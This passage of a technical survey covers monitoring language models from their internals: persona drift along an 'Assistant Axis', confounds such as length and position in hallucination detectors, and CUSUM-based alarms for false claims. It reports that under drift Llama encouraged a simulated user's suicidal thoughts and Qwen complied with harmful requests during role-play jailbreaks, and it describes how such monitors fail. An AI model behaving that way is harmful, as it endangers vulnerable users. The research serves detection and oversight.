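*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits. The method's quality depends on how well the sample responses show the trait. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) uses six pairs of opposite traits to show people how a model's behaviour drifts. Its first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly because Llama had refused many of the prompts and the AI judge had misclassified some responses. More samples and a stronger judge solved both problems.

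In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model departs from its usual character as a whole. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of all the roles to the average for the model's default behaviour. A high reading means the model is acting as its usual assistant character.

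The researchers then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The readings stayed in the normal range for coding and writing help. For all three models, they fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama's reading declined gradually until the model encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

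A falling reading may reflect the user's messages more than a change that builds up inside the model. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's reading, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from one response to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reading depends mostly on the latest message, although that message depends on the earlier conversation. In another case, while Qwen was playing a dealer in illegal information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought its reading back to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, after complying with every earlier one.

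To see whether a low reading predicts harm, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The correlation between the reading from the first turn and the rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Farther from that end, the rate of harm also depended on the kind of role. The angel and demon roles were similarly far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

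The axis does seem to affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues tried *activation capping*, which raises any reading below a minimum τ to τ and leaves the others alone. If v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 2, a hidden state with a reading of 0.5 moves 1.5 units along the axis, and one with a reading of 3 does not move. The best setting, applied to several layers at once, cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

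The evidence on drift comes from simulated users and from three models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off. Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis to monitor deployed models in real time, which would require choosing an alarm threshold. That would be difficult because some harmless requests, such as asking for a story in a rougher, more ironic voice, also lower the reading.

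## What else a detection score may be measuring: length, position and dataset

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a widely used set of correct and hallucinated answers, just by counting tokens. Dahlem and colleagues tested how well response length alone predicts the label on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | AUROC of length alone | Correlation between length and hallucination |
|---|---|---|
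| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 0.96 | +0.70 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.74 | −0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.56 | −0.13 |

On HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of responses are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. Any internal signal that varies with length can therefore score well on HaluEval without detecting falsehood. On the other two benchmarks, hallucinated responses tend to be slightly shorter.

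### How length affects internal signals

If a head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens, the self-attention weight at position i is 1/i. The self-attention score, which averages the logarithms of these weights, is then −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for a text of 100, although the head behaves the same way in both. The sink score of the first token falls from 0.29 to 0.05 over the same change in length. Real heads spread their attention less evenly, so their numbers will differ. LapEigvals also depends on length because it combines these two quantities.

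Scores based on the spectrum of hidden states can also depend on length. LLM-Check's hidden-state score includes a term that changes with log(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens, so that term changes by 2.4 between 10 and 100 tokens. Rescaling doesn't reliably remove the dependence. In GPT-2, one eigenvalue feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by √n changed the correlation to −0.61.

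The average entropy of the token probabilities depends much less on response length. A longer response makes the average steadier but doesn't raise or lower it. The highest entropy in a response, however, tends to rise with length because there are more tokens where the entropy could be unusually high.

### Comparing responses of similar length

To compute length-controlled AUROC, Dahlem and colleagues sort the responses by length and divide them into equal-sized groups. They use the fewest groups that leave score and length almost uncorrelated within each group, and each group must have at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct response. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length and subtract the prediction from the score. They then average the groups' AUROCs, weighting each by its number of pairs.

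Suppose the short responses include 10 hallucinated and 90 correct ones, the medium responses 50 of each, and the long responses 98 hallucinated and 2 correct. Pairing each hallucinated response with each correct one in the same group gives 900, 2,500 and 196 pairs. If the groups' AUROCs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the average weighted by number of pairs is 0.69. The long group gets little weight, which is appropriate because an AUROC based on only two correct responses is unreliable.

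Under this procedure, length itself scored about 0.5, and other scores fell by up to 0.28. The score for conductance, which measures bottlenecks in attention, fell by 0.13 on HaluEval with the small model Pythia-160M. The score for hidden-state features fell by about 0.09, and the score for output entropy changed by only about 0.01.

Dahlem and colleagues say their attention-graph features keep AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, but only 15 of the 45 values they report for their four smaller models fall in that range. The other 30 are lower. On TruthfulQA, where length matters least, no value exceeds 0.61. The best results come from HaluEval, where length is hardest to control for because few response lengths have plenty of both correct and hallucinated examples.

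Dahlem and colleagues also used the labels to choose each score's sign, which turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. With 150 hallucinated and 150 correct responses, a purely random score would then average an AUROC of about 0.53 rather than 0.5.

The models in this study processed answers supplied with the benchmarks instead of generating their own. HaluEval's hallucinated answers come from ChatGPT, so the models' internal signals could partly reflect ChatGPT's phrasing. The results also don't show how these signals behave when a model generates an error itself.

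### When the sign reverses

On HaluEval, 47.5% of hallucinated responses were in the third of responses with the lowest conductance, but on MedHallu, 45.1% were in the third with the highest. If conductance were unrelated to hallucination, both figures would be about 33%. Dahlem and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposite failures. Attention can concentrate on too few tokens, which lowers conductance, or spread so widely that the relevant tokens get too little of it.

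Length could also explain at least part of the reversal. Hallucinated responses are longer on HaluEval but shorter on MedHallu, so a feature that falls with length would reverse in this way. Dahlem and colleagues report that the reversal persists under length control, but the sign was consistent across length groups in only 7 of 12 model-dataset pairs.

Whatever the cause, a fixed threshold would fail, because a rule set on HaluEval to flag low conductance would flag correct answers on MedHallu more often than hallucinated ones. A reported AUROC of 0.61 on MedHallu would fall to 0.39 if the detector kept the sign used on HaluEval.

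Dahlem and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the sign and threshold for each use. This could work for a system that only answers medical questions, but a general assistant would need a way to choose the right rule for each response. Flagging both very high and very low scores would avoid the choice of sign, but it would work only if normal responses to every kind of question scored in the same middle range.

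### Supplied answers and surface cues

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build benchmarks. It tests 22 methods on six datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

Their clearest evidence comes from DRIFT, a probe they designed that uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. Part of the drop may occur because a model's own errors are harder to detect than the ChatGPT errors in HaluEval, but a detector in use would face the model's own errors.

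Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that a simple comparison of word frequencies, with no internal signal, reaches 0.98 on HaluEval. This is weaker evidence than the length result that surface features separate HaluEval's answers. The formula measures the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, which gives one number per question and so cannot rank the two answers. If they instead compared each response with the reference, the control had access to the correct answer, which a real detector would not have.

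On RAGTruth, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.47, and SAPLMA, a standard linear probe on a single layer, had 0.46. *PARALLAX* states in its text that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but its main table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The test set has only 100 responses, about 31 of them hallucinated, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.12. The probes may carry no signal on RAGTruth, or a modest one that this test was too small to detect.

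The same two probes did well on another dataset, HaluBench. Their AUROCs were about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the problem because its prompts contain no answers. Yet their word-frequency control scored 0.77 on it, so surface cues may explain part of this result too.

### Position in an image caption

A token's position in the text can mislead a detector in much the same way as length. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that write captions for photographs. They counted an object as hallucinated if the caption named it but the image's annotations did not include it. Such errors are more common late in a caption, so the researchers tried using an object's position as a detector. These are the average AUROCs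 over six models:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.813 |
| PAS | Attention to the caption so far | 0.812 |
| Relative position | Position divided by caption length | 0.805 |
| Position | Number of tokens from the start | 0.797 |
| GLSim | Similarity of hidden states to the prompt and image | 0.795 |
| Internal Confidence | How well the image's hidden states predict the object | 0.762 |
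| Contextual Lens | Similarity of hidden states to the image | 0.732 |
| Entropy | Token probabilities | 0.719 |

A detector's scores can correlate strongly with position without depending on it. To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object towards the start and removed the earlier content. In a second test, they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the content but kept the position much the same. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS scores after deletion, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. PAS is probably sensitive to position because it adds up attention to the earlier caption tokens, and later words have more of them.

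SVAR and PAS kept most of their accuracy on this model when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, so they could hardly have been checking the objects against the image. When asked to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, the model hallucinated earlier in its captions, and both detectors fell to near chance.

Some of the other signals added information beyond position. A classifier trained on position, SVAR and PAS had an average precision, which summarises precision at different levels of recall, of 0.53, hardly better than with position alone. Adding the two similarity measures raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and token probabilities to 0.71. The dependence on position also varied between models. In Qwen3-VL 8B, SVAR had an AUROC of 0.793, clearly above the 0.739 for position.

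### Transfer to other datasets and languages

If a probe has learned a general sign of error, it should still work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. Trained on HaluEval, it scored 0.725 on HaluBench, compared with 0.804 when trained on HaluBench itself. Most of the other transfers were close to chance. (The 0.804 is lower than the 0.915 in their main results, and they do not explain the difference.)

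Some transfers were much worse than chance. When trained on RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. The same probe scored only 0.437 on RAGTruth itself, so it had learned nothing useful about hallucination from that dataset. It was probably responding to another property of the text, perhaps style or length, that differs between correct and hallucinated answers in HaluBench.

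Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic. Six models answered TruthfulQA questions in English and in an Arabic translation, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector was a small neural network trained on how hidden states and attention change between layers, together with statistics of the token probabilities. These are its AUROCs, with the training language first:

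| Model | English → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | Arabic → English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Silma 9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya 8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for Phi-4 Mini and failed for Silma, a model optimised for Arabic. Aya's detector transferred well from English to Arabic but poorly in the other direction. Even the good results required rescaling the features separately for each language, which Alansari and colleagues did using the whole test set for the target language. A monitor couldn't do this for its first Arabic response, but it could after collecting a batch of unlabelled responses.

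Alansari and colleagues also tested the detectors on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, a detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. They attribute this to cleaner training examples in TruthfulQA.

The HalluScore tests contain too few correct answers to settle this. For Phi-4 Mini, the reported F1 scores imply that only 9 of 206 test answers were free of hallucination. With so few, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.19, so the gain from 0.57 to 0.72 could be chance. Alansari and colleagues report that results varied little across six training runs, but every run used the same test answers, so this variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the test set.

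### Errors in the labels

Length can also bias the labels. Many studies label an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the two share in order. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the answer's six words matches. The score is 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "May 1968" and the model answers "June 1968", the score is 0.5, so the rule accepts a wrong answer.

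*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination labels from ROUGE and from GPT-4o mini with human judgement. People confirmed 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE and 74% of those from GPT-4o mini. Most of the 200 answers they checked were ones on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

Changing the labels changed the apparent quality of the detectors. For Mistral 7B's answers to search questions (NQ-Open), the AUROCs were:

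| Detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (how many directions the hidden states use) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| INSIDE | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among samples) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Performance didn't fall for Llama 3.1 8B, where perplexity did about as well as a detector on the same questions and improved from 0.733 to 0.789 on TriviaQA. But the size of the falls for Mistral suggests that the detectors and the ROUGE labels were responding to the same thing, and length is the obvious candidate. INSIDE's score had a correlation of 0.89 with length for Mistral, and answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold. If long answers get both a high detector score and a "hallucinated" label, the detector looks accurate even when the answers are true.

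Dahlem and colleagues report that Santilli, Golinski and colleagues proved in 2025 that a length bias shared by the detector and the labels systematically distorts AUROC rankings. Janiak and colleagues deliberately produced such a distortion by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new information.

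Random labelling errors have the opposite effect. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, in a set with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In *CrossHallu*, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 91.1% of 180 answers. If the disagreements were random errors by GPT-4o, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.91. Label errors can make a detector look better or worse, depending on whether they are related to its signal.

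Judges also follow different rules for non-answers. Alansari and colleagues had GPT-4o count "I don't know" as free of hallucination, while Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A detector that responds strongly to uncertainty would perform better under the second rule than under the first.

Length remained informative even with the better labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for INSIDE. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early errors lead to more errors. Length may therefore be a real warning sign in some settings, but anyone can measure it without access to the model.

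### Controls for a credible evaluation

Length and position are easy to measure, and Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a position baseline with every new detector for vision-language models. A detector could beat this baseline by combining length with a little extra information, and a signal that scores below it may still be useful because it may catch different errors. A more direct test of what an internal signal adds is to train one classifier on length and position and another on the same inputs plus the signal, then compare them on new responses.

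Controlling for length also requires data with many correct and many hallucinated responses at every length. Statistical adjustment cannot supply the comparisons missing from HaluEval. A monitor that runs during generation has no access to the final length, so its evaluation should compare tokens at similar positions.

The responses should come from the model under test. Human annotators should check a sample of the labels and report error rates separately for short and long answers, because a single agreement figure would not show whether labeling errors depend on length. Researchers should choose the layer, sign and threshold before looking at the test labels, then apply the detector unchanged to a second dataset. If its AUROC there is 0.4, they should report 0.4 rather than reverse the sign and report 0.6, because they would have no labels in deployment to show that the sign was wrong.

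## Finding the token where a false claim begins

A monitor that runs while a model writes must decide after every token whether to raise an alarm. Waiting gives it more evidence, but also lets more of a false claim reach the reader. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and Itkin applied their theory to hallucination. On his benchmark, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens. His fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of hallucination onsets. None of his detectors used hidden states. Other researchers have trained probes to recognise the first false token or an invented name, but did not measure delay the same way.

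### Classifying tokens and raising an alarm

A monitor can classify tokens well and still raise its alarm late. Suppose a false claim is ten tokens long. Monitor A scores the first five tokens like clean tokens and the last five above every clean token. Monitor B scores only the first token above every clean token and the other nine like clean tokens. Over all ten tokens, A has an AUROC of about 0.75 and B about 0.55. But with a threshold just above the highest clean score, B raises the alarm at the first token and A at the sixth.

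In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks that can be confused when results are reported as a single AUROC: judging a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before it begins. They argue that testing a monitor's timing requires an annotated onset and a threshold fixed in advance on separate data. They also compare each monitor with a random one that fires equally often on normal text.

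Itkin measures timing by the delay from onset to alarm and the average run length between false alarms, written γ here. He estimates γ by joining all the clean responses into one stream and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. A γ of 100 allows about one false alarm per clean response, which is a lenient standard for a monitor that interrupts the user.

A delay means little without the run length, because a monitor that fires at every token has no delay. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports that a hidden-state detector crossed its threshold within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of a factual error. It gives no run length for that threshold, so the figure cannot be compared with Itkin's delays.

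### The CUSUM rule

The simplest alarm compares each token's score with a threshold and forgets the earlier tokens. *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. For token t with features x, the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(t) = ln [ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ]

where p₁ is the probability of those features in hallucinated text and p₀ their probability in clean text. An ℓ of 1.5 means that the features are about 4.5 times as probable in hallucinated text. The running total is

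S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), starting from S(0) = 0

and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Take a threshold of 4.6 and a false claim that begins at token 3:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ℓ | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Total S | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The alarm sounds at token 5, a delay of two tokens. No single token supplied enough evidence to reach 4.6.

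The total never falls below zero, so clean text cannot delay a later alarm. Without that rule, the total at token 5 would be only 3.8. After 100 clean tokens with an average ℓ of −0.75, the total would be −75, and it would take dozens of tokens of a false claim to bring it back up.

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of the threshold with a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The change is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

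CUSUM can also monitor a service over many queries, with one score per interaction. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this for detecting shifts in hallucination rates or refusals, for example after a model update. This use of CUSUM detects changes in the system's behaviour across queries, whereas Itkin looks for a change within a single response.

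### Lorden's bound

How fast can any detector be? The answer depends on the false-alarm requirement and on how much evidence each token provides.

In clean text, the average of p₁/p₀ is 1. Starting from any given clean token, the accumulated likelihood ratio therefore has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever reaching γ. A threshold of ln γ on the logarithmic scale is thus high enough to keep false alarms at least γ tokens apart on average. After the onset, each token adds D units of evidence on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between hallucinated and clean features:

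D = the average of ln [ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ] over hallucinated tokens

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Collecting ln γ nats at D nats per token takes about ln γ / D tokens, so

delay ≥ ln γ / D, approximately, when γ is large

Gary Lorden proved this bound in 1971 and showed that CUSUM approaches it as γ grows, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls the first of its kind. He measured delay pessimistically, as the average under the worst possible history before the change. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent observations, and T. L. Lai extended the theory in 1998 to observations that depend on earlier ones.

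Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats for his features. With γ = 100, the bound is 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so in theory a much stricter monitor would be only slightly slower. Allowing only one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would raise the bound to 2.6 tokens.

These figures are rough because the estimate of D treats the features as independent and normally distributed. A method without those assumptions gave 2.8 nats, which gives a bound of 1.6 tokens. Some features are also averages over recent tokens, so neighbouring tokens share some of their evidence and the real minimum is probably higher.

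The theory also assumes that a change lasts, but false spans are often short. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), a companion paper, reports a median span of five words in RAGTruth. In the onset study, a hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance that the next token is also hallucinated, which gives an average span of about 11 tokens. Itkin considers that long enough for the theory to apply, but a detector that needs 11 tokens will often raise an alarm after the first false span has ended.

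### Five detectors on RAGTruth

Itkin tested five detectors on the RAGTruth test set, giving each one 33 numbers per word. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a separate model used to check whether the source supports a sentence. The last six are log-probabilities and related measures. The onset study attributes these six to the model that generated the text, but the companion paper describes computing them with TinyLlama, a small model run on the finished text. Either way, the experiment does not test hidden states or attention.

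The detectors use these features in different ways:

- A Gaussian CUSUM models clean and hallucinated features with normal distributions.
- A logistic regression scores each word and applies a threshold.
- Boosted decision trees do the same, but can respond to combinations of features.
- A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier words, applies a threshold to its score.
- The same network feeds its score into CUSUM.

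The Gaussian CUSUM took about 41 tokens, because normal distributions describe these features badly. The table gives the average delay for the others, with the share of onsets caught in brackets:

| Detector | γ = 50 | γ = 100 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Boosted trees | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
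| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Each delay is an average over only the onsets that the detector caught, so the rows describe different sets of responses. At γ = 100, the fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. To include the misses, Itkin counted each one as the longest possible delay, which is the number of tokens left in the response. The average delay then rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

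Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, so the low recall combines onsets that triggered no alarm with responses that the monitor had already interrupted. For the recurrent network with CUSUM, the share of onsets caught rose from 19% to 32% as the false-alarm requirement became stricter. A stricter threshold cannot add alarms where there were none, but it can raise this share by preventing some alarms before the onset.

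Itkin did not report how random alarms would perform, but this can be roughly estimated. Suppose the first false word is the 50th and 75 more words follow it, which fits the average response length of about 126 words. A monitor that fired at random on 1% of words would catch about 33% of such onsets by chance, with an average delay of 33 words. Logistic regression caught 31% with an average delay of 30.8 words, so its alarms may be hardly better timed than random ones. The recurrent network's alarms came much sooner after the onset than chance would predict.

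A live monitor might be slower than these results suggest. The companion paper's text statistics include each word's relative position in the response, which requires the final length. The support scores apply to whole sentences, so a live monitor could not compute one until the model had finished the sentence. The onset study uses the same 33 features and does not explain how to compute these two during generation.

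### Why a better score mattered more than memory

Between logistic regression and the recurrent network with CUSUM, the delay at γ = 100 fell by 19.3 tokens. Itkin split the gain into three steps:

| Change | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees replace logistic regression | 30.8 | 17.9 |
| CUSUM adds up the trees' scores | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| The recurrent network replaces the trees | 13.4 | 11.5 |

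Two-thirds of the gain came from the first step, in which the detector still scores each word separately. Unlike logistic regression, trees can learn, for example, that an unfamiliar number is more suspicious in a sentence that the source does not support. CUSUM accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The gain from the final step was within the margin of error.

Memory may matter more than this breakdown suggests, because even the detectors that score each word separately receive evidence from earlier words. The features include averages over the last 5, 10 and 20 words and a count of consecutive words missing from the source.

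To explain the remaining distance from the bound, Itkin calculated how much usable evidence the recurrent network's score provides. Let Y be the amount that a word adds to the CUSUM total. Find the positive number ω for which the average of exp(ωY) over clean words is 1. The information rate is then

I = ω × the average of Y over hallucinated words

and the expected delay is about ln γ / I. For a true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I equals D. For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and the average of Y was 0.82, so I was 0.78 nats per word, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. The predicted delay is 4.6/0.78, or 5.9 words. The observed delay was about twice that. The formula assumes independent scores, but the scores of neighbouring words had a correlation of 0.94.

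Scaling the scores to make them more or less confident cannot close this gap. When the values of Y are roughly normal, I is about 2m²/σ², where m is half the difference between the average scores of hallucinated and clean words, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on clean words. Doubling every score doubles both m and σ, so I stays the same.

Itkin also tried adding a feature that measures whether five alternative responses contradict the sentence. The feature contributed an estimated 0.83 nats of new evidence, but the retrained detector was no faster.

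Itkin attributes this to clean and hallucinated text differing more in how widely the features vary than in their averages. The difference in averages accounts for only 0.40 nats. His explanation is supported by a CUSUM designed to respond to changes in variation, which caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees. He suggests that probes on internal states might supply features whose averages differ more, but he did not test any.

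### The first false token

The first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect than later ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed the token probabilities for RAGTruth responses by Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They grouped hallucinated tokens by position within the span and compared each group with non-hallucinated tokens. Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for first tokens, but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones.

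A likely reason is that the model is uncertain when it begins an invented name, but the rest of the name is easy to predict once the first part is written.

Entropy therefore behaves like monitor B. The median false span in these responses was six to eight tokens long. If entropy has an AUROC of 0.8 on the first token of a seven-token span and 0.52 on the other six, its average is only 0.56. An evaluation over all tokens would make entropy look nearly useless, even though it is most informative on the first token, where an alarm is most valuable.

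An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for a reliable alarm, and the result varied widely between responses. Entropy may also be high at the start of any name or number, even a correct one. Snel and Oh compared false spans with clean tokens, both in general and at set positions in a response, but not with the first tokens of correct names. Part of the signal could therefore mark the start of new information rather than an error.

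### Hidden states at the onset

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to label each token as clean, the start of a hallucination, or the continuation of one. A small neural network that scored one token at a time detected the starts with an AUROC of 0.900 on answers from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Its precision was only 32%, because just 2.4% of the tokens were onsets. Among the Mistral 7B answers, which came from RAGTruth, the share was 0.48%. In the table, the last column is an estimate from the reported precision, recall and token counts:

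| Generator | Classifier | Onsets found | Precision | Tokens per false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | One token at a time | 39% | 32% | 50 |
| SmolLM2 | Whole response (BERT-CRF) | 23% | 54% | 200 |
| Mistral 7B | One token at a time | 26% | 19% | 190 |
| Mistral 7B | Whole response (BiLSTM-Attn-CRF) | 21% | 41% | 700 |

The whole-response classifiers use later tokens to decide whether an earlier one was an onset, so they cannot run while the model is writing. The token-by-token classifier can, because a hidden state depends only on the text so far. On Mistral's answers, it found 26% of onsets at exactly the right token, with a false flag about every 190 tokens. Itkin's recurrent network with CUSUM caught 32% at γ = 200, but took 13.3 words on average to do so.

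That comparison favours hidden states, but it is not fair. Gupta and Buscaldi counted every onset in a response, not just the first, and gave credit for a correct flag even if a false one came before it. But they gave no credit for a flag one token late, a delay a user would hardly notice. Their Mistral test contained only 57 onsets, so the 26% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

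The signal does not seem to depend on particular layers or on the model that generated the text. Gupta and Buscaldi first selected the layers where clean and hallucinated states differed most, but a random set of layers found more onsets, and with higher precision. They also ran the finished text through other models. A classifier on Gemma 2 2B's states reached an average precision of 0.471 on SmolLM2's onsets, compared with 0.362 for the same type of classifier on SmolLM2's own states.

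### Live probes for invented names, dates and citations

The beginning of a false claim is often hard to locate, but an invented name or date has clear boundaries. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag such entities as the model writes them. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the people, places, dates and citations by searching the web. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it or provided too little evidence for it.

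The labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with errors inserted into encyclopedia text, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The linear probe uses hidden states near the top of the model, and its training rewards a high score on at least one token of a false entity. This suits cases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights, called LoRA adapters. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers to factual questions:

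| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.712 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.905 | 72% |

The probes kept nearly the same accuracy on medical questions that were not in their training data. The linear probe adds almost no computation and leaves the generated text unchanged. The adapters can change what the model writes, but penalizing such changes during training kept them small with little loss of accuracy.

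These scores measure whether the probe flags an entity but not how early it does so, because each entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. An alarm on the last token of a long citation therefore counts as much as one on the first. The false-alarm rate covers only entities. At a 10% rate, an answer with 40 correct names and dates would produce four false alarms on average, plus any on the words between them.

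Obeso and colleagues also tested the LoRA probe during generation on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score passed a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement that the model did not know the answer. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical.

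Some false claims contain no invented entity. "Marie Curie studied at Oxford" names a real person and a real university, and only the connection between them is false. In such cases the labelling procedure sometimes marks a longer phrase, so the labelled onset may come several tokens before "Oxford", the word that makes the sentence false. An alarm at "Oxford" would then look late even though nothing earlier was wrong.

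## Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong or starts to loop

The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning is harder to define than the first false token in an invented date. Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat five people at a round table and treats the table as a row. It computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, but the answer should be 24, because rotating everyone doesn't produce a new arrangement. The arithmetic is correct and each line follows from the one before, but every step relies on the mistaken plan to treat the table as a row.

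Researchers use at least three rules to choose the step that counts as the error:

- the first step that the problem and the earlier steps do not justify
- the step after which a correct answer is out of reach
- the earliest step where a correction would have led to success.

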